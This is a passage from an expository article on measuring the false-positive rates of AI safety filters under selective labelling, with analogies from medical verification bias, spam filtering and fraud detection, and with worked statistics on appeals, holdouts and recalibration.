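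Successful appeals slightly raise the lower limit on the share of flags that are wrong. If reviewers confirm the 180 reports that visible blocks produce, at least 3.7% of the flags are wrong. The four reports from silent rerouting would put the lower limit under 0.1%. The upper limit stays at 100% until somebody confirms that some flags were right.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive limits of this kind for selective labels, building on work by the economist Charles Manski. To get a single figure, they need extra conditions, including that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label. They use settings with several decision-makers, such as courts that assign defendants to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge may release defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's cases provide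 some information about the strict judge's. A service that applies one threshold to everybody lacks this variation, because it never lets a request above the threshold through.

Well-calibrated scores would reveal the share of wrong flags, but the developer can't check the calibration above the threshold without the same missing labels.

### Recalibrating with labelled cases

Developers normally repair calibration with labelled examples from the whole range of scores. A standard method, temperature scaling, adjusts every score with a single number T:

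new score = σ(z / T), where z = log(score / (1 − score))

Here z is the logarithm of the odds for the original score, and σ turns the result back into a probability. If T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the formula takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models acting as content moderators. The test set had about 1,400 examples from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu fitted one temperature for each model on half of the examples, and calibration error on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been overconfident. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.58.

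The method doesn't change the models' verdicts, so it doesn't remove any false positives. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of the harmless examples and would still flag them after rescaling. Before rescaling, its calibration error was only 3% on the harmful examples but 73% on the harmless ones. A developer with labels only for the harmful examples would have thought its scores were well calibrated.

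A developer with labels only below the threshold can still fit a temperature. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 25% of the requests that score 0.1 turn out to be prohibited. The best temperature is then 2, which changes a score of 0.9 to 0.75. That figure comes entirely from the formula's symmetry around 0.5, because no requests that scored 0.9 were labeled. If most requests that score 0.9 come from toxicologists, the true share of prohibited requests among them might be 5%, and the labels below the threshold would be the same.

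More flexible curves have the same weakness. The classifier may score harmful requests too low because attackers disguise them, and harmless requests too high because honest specialists use alarming words. Measuring how often the disguises work gives little information about how often the specialists' requests are scored too high.

A benchmark with labelled examples on both sides of the threshold avoids this guesswork, but Liu and colleagues point out that developers may not have such a set for real users' requests. Benchmark results can also be misleading if prohibited requests are more common in the benchmark than in real traffic. The invented filter flags 900 of every 1,000 prohibited requests and four of every 1,000 permitted ones. On a benchmark split evenly between the two, its precision would be 99.6%, compared with 18% on the service's real traffic. A developer that recalibrated on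 the benchmark alone would believe that almost every flag was right. The developer could correct for this if it knew how common prohibited requests are in real traffic, but most of those requests are among the flagged ones that nobody has labelled.

### How medicine corrects for partial checks

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new test. The definitive test is often expensive or invasive, so doctors tend to give it to patients who tested positive on the new one. The resulting distortion is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

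*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the correction to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have angiography, the invasive procedure that settled the diagnosis.

| Scan result | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
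| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the checked patients, the scan caught 195 of the 200 who had the disease (97.5%) but cleared only 39 of the 271 who didn't (14.4%). Both figures are misleading because doctors checked 30% of the positive results and 3.5% of the negative ones.

Begg and Greenes assumed that unchecked patients are like checked patients with the same test result. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of positive and negative results, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of checked patients in each group who have the disease. Then:

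share of diseased patients caught = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

share of healthy patients cleared = n₀(1 − p₀) / (n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁))

In the heart data, p₁ is 45.7% and p₀ is 11.4%, which implies about 650 diseased patients among the positive results and 144 among the negative ones. By the corrected figures, the scan detects 81.9% of diseased patients and clears 59.2% of healthy ones. It therefore misses more disease and raises far fewer false alarms than the uncorrected figures suggested.

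The scan's precision is p₁, so the correction doesn't change it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this holds only if doctors decide whom to check based on the test result alone. If they also consider other information about the patient, the precision measured among checked patients can be wrong too.

For a safety filter, a flag corresponds to a positive result. The formulas need some checked cases in each row of the table, and if nobody checks any flags, p₁ is zero divided by zero. Prostate cancer screening has the opposite gap, because doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a cut-off and so know little about cancer in men below it. Similarly, a developer that reviews only flagged cases knows little about what its filter misses.

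The correction is also unreliable when misses are rare, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports. The 81.9% estimate in the heart example depends heavily on the five checked patients who had the disease despite a negative scan, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 93%. Estimates for safety filters are even less reliable. In the invented service, the filter catches 90% of prohibited requests, and a random check of 10,000 requests that it let through would find one prohibited request on average. The check would find none 37% of the time, and the developer would conclude that the filter catches everything. If it found two, the developer would estimate that the filter catches 82%.

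Researchers can easily miss verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had a bias their authors hadn't recognised.

### Why appeals break the correction

The correction works only if the choice of whom to check depends on recorded information, such as the test result or the patient's age, and not on anything unrecorded that is related to the disease.

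Reviewers who choose flags by score satisfy this condition. They often start with the filter's least confident verdicts, because errors are more common there. When Hu set aside the least confident half of one model's verdicts for human review, the error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% overall. The reviewed cases therefore make the filter look worse than it is. The developer can correct for this because it has recorded every score, but it must also check a few of the confident verdicts.

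Users choose which cases to appeal, and they know things the filter has no record of. A pharmacist knows why she asked about a toxin. Someone planning a poisoning also knows why they asked, and may not appeal for fear of attracting attention.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated both situations in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, using a perfectly calibrated model whose precision was 75%. When the chance of seeing a label depended only on recorded features, the calibration plots stayed accurate, but the measured precision was 63% if hard cases were more likely to have labels and 85% if easy ones were. When the chance depended on the true label, the calibration plots were wrong too. In one simulation, all the negative cases had labels but only half of the positive ones did, so the model appeared to overestimate risk and its precision appeared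 to be 61%.

Appeals would produce that pattern if people with permitted requests were twice as likely to appeal as people with prohibited ones. Corbin and colleagues recovered the right answers by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were less likely to be labeled, which they could do because they had set those probabilities themselves. A developer could do the same with a holdout, but it can't control who appeals.

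A study of heart diagnosis found a much worse distortion in real data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. All the training patients had gone to an emergency department and then had cardiac catheterisation, another invasive test. The models learned to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days.

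The study scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among patients who had the invasive test. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. Scores below 0.5 mean that the patients ranked as safer were more likely to have an event. Untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis, so the study used a different outcome for them, which may explain some of the drop. But if the new outcome were only harder to predict, the scores would move towards 0.5, not below it.

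Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the doctors' reasons for testing. Doctors send some patients with a normal ECG for the invasive test because of their symptoms or blood results. Many of these patients do have heart disease, so among tested patients a normal ECG can become a sign of disease. The models learned this pattern, which was false for untested patients. In a simulation of the same process, a model scored 0.378 among untested patients. Using only the ECG information to correct for who was tested did not change the score. Adding the doctors' unrecorded reason for testing to the correction raised it to 0.638.

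A filter trained on the results of appeals could learn something backwards in the same way. Here is an invented example:

| Flagged requests | Permitted | Prohibited | Upheld appeals | Rejected appeals | Flags that are wrong | Appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 500 | 500 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 96% |
| Programming | 900 | 100 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 82% |

In this example, toxicologists with a legitimate reason for their request appeal often, while people with a bad reason hardly ever do. A developer who relied on appeals would loosen the toxicology filter first, even though the programming filter is wrong far more often. Recording the subject of each request doesn't correct this, because the skew comes from who appeals within each subject.

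### How far appeals can be from the error rate

In the invented service, 180 people with permitted requests report a visible block. Suppose that 90% of the 900 people with prohibited requests also see the notice, and that 10% of those appeal, perhaps because they hope a reviewer will give in. That adds 81 appeals. If the reviewers judge every case correctly, they uphold 180 of 261 appeals, or 69%, while 82% of flags are actually wrong.

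The gap is modest only because of the numbers chosen. Let k be the chance that someone with a prohibited request appeals, divided by the chance that someone with a permitted one does. Then:

wrong flags / correct flags = k × (upheld appeals / rejected appeals)

In the example, k is 2 because 9% of people with flagged prohibited requests appeal, compared with 4.5% of people with flagged permitted ones. A developer wouldn't know k. Arifin and Yusof describe the statistician Zhou's extension of the Begg and Greenes method, which handles an unknown ratio by trying a range of plausible values. If k could be anything from 0.5 to 5, the 261 appeals are consistent with anywhere from 53% to 92% of flags being wrong.

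Data from American health insurance suggest that k can be much further from 1. Private Medicare Advantage insurers must often approve treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, and that insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals. Government inspectors reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals from one week of 2019. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that only 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

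Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong, 75 were appealed, and at least 60 of those appeals succeeded. If each successful appeal corrected a wrong refusal, people appealed almost half of the wrong refusals and fewer than 2% of the right ones, which makes k about 0.04. KFF notes that some appeals may have succeeded because the original request lacked paperwork, so those refusals may have been correct at the time. Either way, someone who treated the appeals as a fair sample of refusals would have put the error rate at over 80%, when it was probably nearer 13%.

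### Reports as an alarm

Appeals are better at showing that the number of errors has changed than at measuring it. The expected number of valid reports is:

R = F × a × b

F is the number of false positives, a is the chance that the user notices the intervention, and b is the chance that a user who notices sends a report. If a and b stay the same, R is proportional to F, and the developer doesn't need to know a or b.

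With visible blocks, R is 4,000 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 180. If false positives double, R rises to 360. When people report independently of each other, a count like this typically varies by about its square root, here 13, so chance can't plausibly explain a rise of 180. With silent rerouting, the same doubling raises reports from 4 to 8, and the typical variation is 2.

Suppose the million requests are one week's traffic. With silent rerouting, the developer would get eight or more reports in about 5% of ordinary weeks. If it waited for ten reports before investigating, it would rarely investigate an ordinary week, but it would miss 72% of weeks in which false positives had doubled. With hidden quality reduction, a is zero, so reports would never reach the threshold.

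A cautious developer might investigate only when reports exceed the usual number by three times the ordinary variation. The smallest increase in false positives that would typically reach this level is:

3 / √R

That is about 22% for visible blocks and 150% for silent rerouting. Even 22% is close to 900 extra false positives, so a fault that affects 40 toxicologists won't show up in the total. To find it, the developer would have to sort the reports by subject and read them.

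The alarm can also go off when accuracy hasn't changed. One popular post can send hundreds of people to the feedback button in a day, which breaks the assumption that they report independently. People's willingness to appeal can also change over time. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals appealed rose to 11.5% by 2024, while the share of appeals that succeeded stayed above 80% every year. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) shows that both rates vary by type of care. People appealed 36% of refusals for long-term hospitals and won 36% of those appeals, but for nursing facilities they appealed 18% and won 95%. If the mix of refusals changed, both overall rates could change even if the insurers were just as accurate as before.

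A developer can rule out some of these explanations by comparing appeals with its own count of flags. A doubling of false positives would raise that count from 4,900 to 8,900. The count alone doesn't show whether the filter has become worse or more people are sending prohibited requests. With visible blocks, the appeals help to separate the two:

| What changes | Flags | Upheld appeals | Rejected appeals | Appeals upheld | Flags that are wrong |
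|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,900 | 180 | 81 | 69% | 82% |
| False positives double | 8,900 | 360 | 81 | 82% | 90% |
| Flagged prohibited requests double | 5,800 | 180 | 162 | 53% | 69% |
| Everyone becomes twice as likely to appeal | 4,900 | 360 | 162 | 69% | 82% |

The share of appeals that reviewers uphold is an inaccurate estimate in every row, but it moves in the right direction each time and does not change when only people's willingness to appeal has changed. Under silent rerouting, the developer would expect 4, 8, 4 and 8 upheld appeals in the four rows, too few to tell the rows apart reliably in a single week.

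## Spam filtering: junk folders and silent deletion

Email providers were dealing with false positives long before AI companies were. In spam filtering, a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter flags as spam. Providers can refuse a suspicious message, put it in a junk folder, or delete it without telling anyone, so email has both open and hidden interventions.

### Who finds out

When one mail server offers a message to another, the receiving server replies with a numeric code. Code 250 means it accepts the message and takes responsibility for delivering it, and code 550 means it refuses. After a refusal, the sender's server normally notifies the sender that the message didn't arrive.

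| Treatment | What the sender learns | What the recipient learns | Who can still read the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It did not arrive | Nothing | The sender |
| Junk folder | Nothing | That the filter flagged it, if they look in the folder | Both |
| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nothing | The sender, who has no reason to look |

Suppose a filter flags a job application. If the server refuses it, the applicant can phone the employer. If it goes to the junk folder, the employer may find it there and mark it as legitimate. If the server deletes it silently, the applicant will probably assume the employer wasn't interested.

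A server can also accept a message and send a notice of non-delivery later, but spammers often forge the return address, so the notice may go to a stranger. For this reason, *RFC 5429*, a standard for mail-filtering scripts, encourages servers to refuse messages during the original exchange and lets them skip the later notice if the message is probably spam. An AI service doesn't have this excuse for silence because the person who sent the request is waiting for the answer.

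Network operators argued about silent deletion on the mailing list NANOG (2006). One thought that a false-positive rate below one in a million was small enough to do without feedback. Another asked what the downside would be of sending rejection code 550 instead, since it would help a real person whose message the filter had caught by mistake. A rate that low is also very hard to verify when nobody hears about the errors. To be 95% confident of it, an operator would have to check about three million randomly chosen messages and find no mistakes.

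### What the mail standard allows

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, permits silent deletion but calls it "extremely dangerous" and says it violates a long tradition that mail "is either delivered or returned". Klensin advises operators to consider it only when they have "very high confidence" that the messages are seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate (Section 6.2). Klensin also warns that misuse could undermine confidence in the whole mail system. Once people know that mail sometimes vanishes, they can't tell whether someone who doesn't reply ignored their message or never received it.

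The required confidence depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision is only 18% in the invented AI service, so its developer couldn't be highly confident that a typical flag was correct.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes RFC 5321, has approved a successor. The July 2025 draft, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), keeps the warning almost word for word but also adds a category of messages that servers may silently drop, those that "pose a significant risk". According to the approval text for IETF's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the successor will replace RFC 5321 and be published with two companion documents. One of these, Klensin and Murchison's *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (2026), was still waiting for author input in early November 2026 and still cited the successor as a draft, so RFC 5321 appears to remain the published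 standard.

The new wording is closer to the case for hiding an AI safeguard because it mentions danger as well as fraud. But it still requires very high confidence, and a developer that sets a wide safety margin knowingly accepts many flags that are probably wrong.

Klensin also describes a long-running dispute about malformed messages from faulty software. Some operators want servers to reject these messages because they think nothing else will get the software repaired. Others want servers to fix or deliver them because users prefer their mail to arrive. An AI service makes a similar choice when it passes a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it.

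### Do people look in the junk folder?

A junk folder helps correct mistakes only if people open it. When the security publication Virus Bulletin polled more than 1,000 visitors to its website, 52% said they regularly checked for false positives, 26% said they did so occasionally, and 12% said they never did (*More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering*, 2008).

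These figures probably overstate how often ordinary people checked. The respondents chose to take part, and people who visit a website about computer security are likely to think about spam filters more than most. They also reported their own habits and may have exaggerated how often they checked. Someone who checks regularly can still miss a legitimate message among hundreds of subject lines.

Google's engineers had a much less encouraging view at about the same time. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam* that many Gmail users "hardly ever look in their spam folder to report false positives". They don't give a percentage, but Google could observe what users did without asking them. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) also wrote, in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, that users very rarely open their spam folders, but they don't give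 a figure either.

Taylor and colleagues first say that users' rare need to check the folder shows the filter's high precision, but later describe the lack of checking as a severe problem for training. The second interpretation is more convincing. People may stop looking because they have never found a mistake in the folder or because it is tedious to read, and once they stop, they cannot know how many mistakes it contains.

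### How clicks train the filter

In Taylor and colleagues' account, Gmail used corrections in two ways. It scored the reputation of each source of mail, such as a domain or a server's address, by how much spam and legitimate mail the source sent, and it put messages from sources with a very low reputation straight into spam. It also used labelled messages to learn new rules for recognising abuse.

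The reputation score counted the filter's own verdicts as well as clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". This helped the service react quickly, without waiting for clicks. But if the filter wrongly flagged a clinic's mail, the clinic's reputation could fall, making the filter more likely to flag its next message. Patients could raise the score again by clicking "Not Spam", but only if they found the messages.

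Users give feedback mainly when the filter is wrong, so the developer has to guess which of the other messages the filter classified correctly. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 people report it. If the developer treats the other 700 copies as legitimate, 70% of its labels for this campaign are wrong. The problem is worse in the junk folder because fewer people look there, and any legitimate message that nobody moves back to the inbox can be mistaken for correctly identified spam.

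Taylor and colleagues say Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages and avoid such errors. It also used semi-supervised learning, which trains on a small number of labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

Google considered sorting the spam folder by score to help users find false positives. But spammers regularly tested whether their messages got through, and the order would have shown them how suspicious each message looked to the filter. Spammers with Gmail accounts could already see which messages landed in the folder, so Google was willing to reveal that a message had been classified as spam, but not its score. An AI service can similarly tell users that a filter acted without telling them which words triggered it.

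### The Hotmail Feedback Loop

Microsoft didn't wait for people to open their junk folders. For its webmail service Hotmail, it recruited volunteers and regularly asked them about their own mail. Yih, Goodman and Hulten, in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, describe how the system worked in 2005, when it polled more than 100,000 volunteers a day:

1. The system chose a message addressed to a volunteer.
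2. It sent the volunteer a special copy, even if the filter had junked or deleted the original.
3. The volunteer labelled the copy as good or spam.
4. Microsoft used the labels to train and test its filters.

By 2007 the system polled more than 200,000 volunteers daily. Chang, Yih and McCann report in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* that it chose messages at random, whether they were heading for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion. In April and May of that year it collected 2,672,222 labelled messages, and the volunteers called 58.1% of them spam.

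This removes much of the bias in ordinary reports, because the volunteers didn't have to suspect a mistake or look for the message, and they labelled correct decisions as well as wrong ones. A Microsoft patent, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, gives the same reason for asking about both good mail and spam. It also describes a version in which messages selected for polling are exempt from the filter's usual treatment, so they serve as a small holdout.

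The sample was not perfectly random. Each volunteer received at most one request a day, so a message to someone who got 100 a day had at most a 1% chance of selection, compared with up to 20% for a message to someone who got five. Microsoft could correct for this by giving each label from the busier volunteer 20 times as much weight.

Microsoft could not correct the other gap in the same way. Chang and colleagues say the system immediately deleted a significant fraction of mail, for example from senders on block lists of known spammers, and that this mail never entered the poll. Weighting could not make up for its absence because these messages had no chance of selection, so Microsoft could learn least from its volunteers about the mail it blocked most confidently. If a university's mail server ended up on a block list by mistake, volunteers would never see any of its messages, and the poll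 would show no false positives from the university.

Internal studies found that the sample was still a reasonable approximation of the mail Hotmail users received, but this doesn't show whether the block lists were right.

### When users disagree or make mistakes

Even a perfectly random poll depends on the judgment of the people who answer it. Yih and colleagues estimated that very roughly 3% of the volunteers' labels were wrong. Some volunteers labelled viruses as good, along with phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A filter trained on those labels learns to let through the messages best at fooling people.

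Other labels conflict even though no one is clearly wrong. Chang and colleagues found groups of nearly identical messages in the Hotmail data and compared their labels. About a quarter of the messages in these groups belonged to mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. One subscriber may want a newsletter that another finds annoying, and some people report newsletters as spam instead of unsubscribing. Chang and colleagues call such messages "gray mail" and estimate that they make up at least 8.1% to 21.2% of all messages, depending on how much recipients must disagree for a message to count as gray.

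They tried treating the disagreement as error by giving every copy of a message the label most recipients chose. Correcting the training data this way improved the filter only slightly. The filter scored much better when they corrected the test data too, but mainly because the test no longer counted the minority's preferences.

Their own solution was to combine a shared filter with a simple estimate for each user:

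spam share for a user = (s + β × P) / (n + β)

Here n is the number of messages the user has labelled, s is the number the user called spam, P is the overall share of spam, and β sets how many labels it takes for the user's own record to outweigh the average. Suppose P is 58% and β is 10. A user who called two of 40 messages spam gets an estimate of about 16%, and one who has labelled nothing gets 58%. If the shared filter gives a newsletter an 80% chance of being spam, the combined estimate falls to about 35% for the first user and stays at 80% for the second.

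With this method, the filter caught up to 40% more spam from gray mail at a low false-positive rate. The method also limits the effect of one person's unusual preferences on everyone else. An AI developer could not safely use it for a weapons filter, because anyone could loosen their own filter by repeatedly insisting that their requests were harmless. The developer would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check.

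Mistaken reports can seriously damage a filter that trains on them directly. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) tested leading filters, including recent winners of the TREC spam-filtering evaluations, where filters given accurate labels had achieved nearly perfect results. They found that inaccurate labels could harm or even break these filters. Modifying the filters to tolerate errors worked when the errors were uniformly random, but much less well with the mistakes people naturally make.

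Wrong labels can do more damage when they are concentrated in one kind of mail. Suppose 3% of all labels are wrong and newsletters that people signed up for make up 5% of mail. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 97% of the newsletter labels are still right, and a filter can learn from the majority. If the same number of mistakes are all on newsletters, 60% of the newsletter labels are wrong, and the filter learns to junk them.

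Some false reports are deliberate. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes giving more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved reliable. This makes it harder for a spammer to influence the filter with a batch of new accounts. But it would also give little weight to a pharmacist's first report of a false positive, and an AI developer may hear from very few pharmacists.

### An experiment with political email

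Iqbal and colleagues tested whether corrections change how a filter behaves. Before the 2020 US election, they created 102 new email accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They analysed 318,108 messages that arrived between July and November.

In the study's 22 untouched accounts on each service, Gmail sent 67.6% of right-wing candidates' mail to spam but only 8.2% of left-wing candidates' mail. Outlook sent 95.8% of left-wing mail and 75.4% of right-wing mail to spam. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for left-wing mail.

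On each service, the team used three further groups of four accounts. In one group they read every message daily. From mid-September, they moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder every five days in the second group, and everything from the spam folder to the inbox in the third. The results for Gmail after five rounds of moving messages were:

| What the team did | Left-wing mail in spam | Right-wing mail in spam |
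|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved everything from inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved everything from spam to inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

Gmail changed how it filtered mail after messages were first moved out of the spam folder. Time alone can't explain the improvement, because in the untouched accounts the share of right-wing mail going to spam rose as the election approached. This is good evidence that explicit corrections can work quickly, at least for the person who makes them.

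Outlook's and Yahoo's filters barely changed when users moved messages out of spam. Outlook's spam rate fell by only 5 percentage points for left-wing mail and 8.3 points for right-wing mail. Users could see the filter's decisions and easily correct them, yet most mail of the same kind still went to spam. A visible intervention therefore lets users correct errors but doesn't ensure that the company acts on the corrections.

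Reading the messages had almost no effect on any of the services. An AI developer should be similarly cautious about treating a user's continued conversation as evidence that a flag was right.

The experiment tested each interaction on only four new accounts per service, and the team moved every message out of the spam folder, which few real people would do. It also doesn't show whether one person's corrections help anyone else. Not all the flagged messages were clear false positives. The accounts had subscribed to the mail, but Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may have learned from real voters who reported similar messages as spam. They concluded that filters should treat the parties fairly from the start, since most undecided voters were unlikely to move campaign mail out of spam.

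### What a junk folder preserves

A junk folder keeps the original message, so a recipient who finds it a week later can read it, decide whether it was spam, and reply to the sender. When an AI service secretly weakens an answer, it usually never generates the better one. The user therefore has nothing to compare the answer with, and the developer would have to rerun the request without the intervention to see what difference it made.

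A service could still keep part of what makes the junk folder useful by giving users a list of their flagged requests, with the date and the model that answered each one, but not the withheld material. A user who later discovered a bad answer could then check whether a filter had been involved. The list would have to include every intervention, or users would mistake bad answers caused by unlisted interventions for ordinary mistakes.

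Email also involves two people, so a sender who gets no reply can phone and ask whether the message arrived. People therefore sometimes discover even silent deletion. According to Iqbal and colleagues, several candidates in 2020 complained that email services were filtering their campaign mail, even though a junk folder gives the sender no notice. With an AI service, the same person sends the request and reads the answer. Nobody else expects a particular answer, and a weakened one is not obviously missing anything.

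However, email providers can rely more on user reports than AI developers can. Google defined spam as anything the user didn't want, so a click on "Not Spam" was almost enough to establish that a message wasn't spam, except in cases of phishing and other deception. An AI user who reports a false positive is defending their own request against a rule the developer wrote, so the developer can't rely on the report alone.

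## Fraud and credit: declined cases with unknown outcomes

When a bank declines a card payment, the customer knows immediately, but the bank doesn't find out whether the payment would have been fraudulent, because it never happens. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. An email user can open a junked message later and see what it was, but a loan that was never made has no outcome to check. Banks and lenders therefore end up with selective labels, meaning they see outcomes only for the cases they approved, even when their interventions are fully visible.

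The unknown cases can far outnumber the known ones. In the 2012 records that *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses, the American loan company LendingClub refused 337,277 of 390,644 applications, or 86%.

### How a card payment gets its label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card.
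2. Simple rules block requests that look plainly fraudulent.
3. The remaining payments go through.
4. Hand-written rules and a classifier compare each payment with the cardholder's earlier spending and score it for risk.
5. The highest scores raise alerts.
6. An investigator calls the cardholder, labels the payment genuine or fraudulent, and blocks the card if it was fraud.
7. The other payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them or until enough time has passed, perhaps a month, for the company to assume they were genuine.

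A payment that the rules block in the second step never gets a label. The classifier acts only after the money has moved, so a false positive leads to a phone call with the customer instead of a failed purchase, and the call provides the label.

Investigators can check only a few alerts a day. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the wait for a check ranges from a few minutes to several days. Disputes take longer because, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains, cardholders first have to notice that someone has misused their card. A dispute leads to a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller.

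The last step labels a payment genuine if the cardholder says nothing. Some of those labels are wrong, because people overlook small frauds on their statements. But silence is much better evidence here than it is for a safety filter's flags, because a cardholder who doesn't report a fraud loses money.

### Separating early labels from late ones

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to combine the investigators' labels with the late ones. They replayed day by day the records of more than 76 million online purchases by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Each day a classifier picked the 100 riskiest cards, and the team revealed the true labels for recent purchases on those cards. All other labels arrived seven days late.

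The obvious approach is to pool all the labels and train one classifier on them. The team instead trained one classifier on investigators' labels and another on late labels, then averaged their two probabilities. The results for 2014–15 were:

| Labels used for training | Alerted payments that were fraud | Checked cards that had fraud | Ranking score over all payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
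| Both kinds, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, in separate classifiers | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| All labels with no delay (impossible in practice) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

The ranking score is the chance that the classifier rates a random fraud as riskier than a random genuine payment.

Separating the labels raised the number of fraudulent cards found by 12 for every 100 that investigators checked, and by 13 in the 2013–14 data. When the team pooled the labels, the many late ones outweighed the few from investigators, which were more recent and covered the kinds of payment that were hardest to judge.

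The classifier trained only on investigators' feedback was good at choosing whom to call but had the worst ranking score, because its training data included hardly any ordinary payments. A developer that trains a safety filter only on reviewed flags could likewise end up with a filter that is more precise among the flags but worse at recognizing normal traffic.

With a standard statistical correction, the precision of alerts from the investigators-only classifier fell from 73% to 68% in 2014–15 and from 73% to 59% in 2013–14, although the corrected version also used a different kind of decision tree. The correction gives more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely check, so that the labelled payments resemble the whole population. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think it failed because it gave the least weight to the most suspicious payments, which matter most for alerts. The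 same correction worked when they picked the labelled payments at random from purchases over €500.

Even with the best method, 63 of every 100 checked cards had no fraud. Each of those calls would confirm a false positive for the company without anyone having to complain. When the team raised the limit on calls from 100 cards a day to 300, in a test with a 15-day delay, the number of fraudulent cards found rose from 40% to 48% of the maximum possible within each limit.

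The calls still provide little information about fraud that never raises an alert. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would agree to check payments that look genuine, since every such check means skipping a riskier one. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that companies should accept this trade-off. It proposes choosing cases partly at random, so that investigators usually check the riskiest ones and occasionally check the safest-looking ones.

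### Stripe's deliberate exceptions

The payments company Stripe blocks risky payments before they go through, so it can't learn from later disputes whether they were fraudulent. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explained how the company dealt with this.

In Manapat's account, a team trains a classifier on payments from January to September 2013, tests it on October's, and blocks payments that score above 50. A year later, the team repeats the process with the same features and algorithm. The new classifier is much worse, because the old one has been blocking the payments the new one needs to learn from. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat said this didn't explain such a dramatic drop. The abstract of his 2015 talk of the same name adds that if the old classifier catches some types of fraud better than others, the new one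 will concentrate on the types the old one missed.

Manapat also imagined a business complaining that the filter was blocking its known good customers. The complaint might be right, but the company couldn't tell how common the problem was or what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70.

Stripe's answer was a holdout. It let a small random share of the payments it would have blocked go through, and waited to see which ones turned out to be fraud. Manapat illustrated the calculation with made-up numbers:

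| | Payments | Let through | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Of the 5,000 exceptions, 80% were fraudulent, so the filter's precision is about 80%. Each exception represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the filter would flag about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 legitimate payments. It would catch 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, or 89%. A company that relied on complaints could only guess how many legitimate payments its filter flagged.

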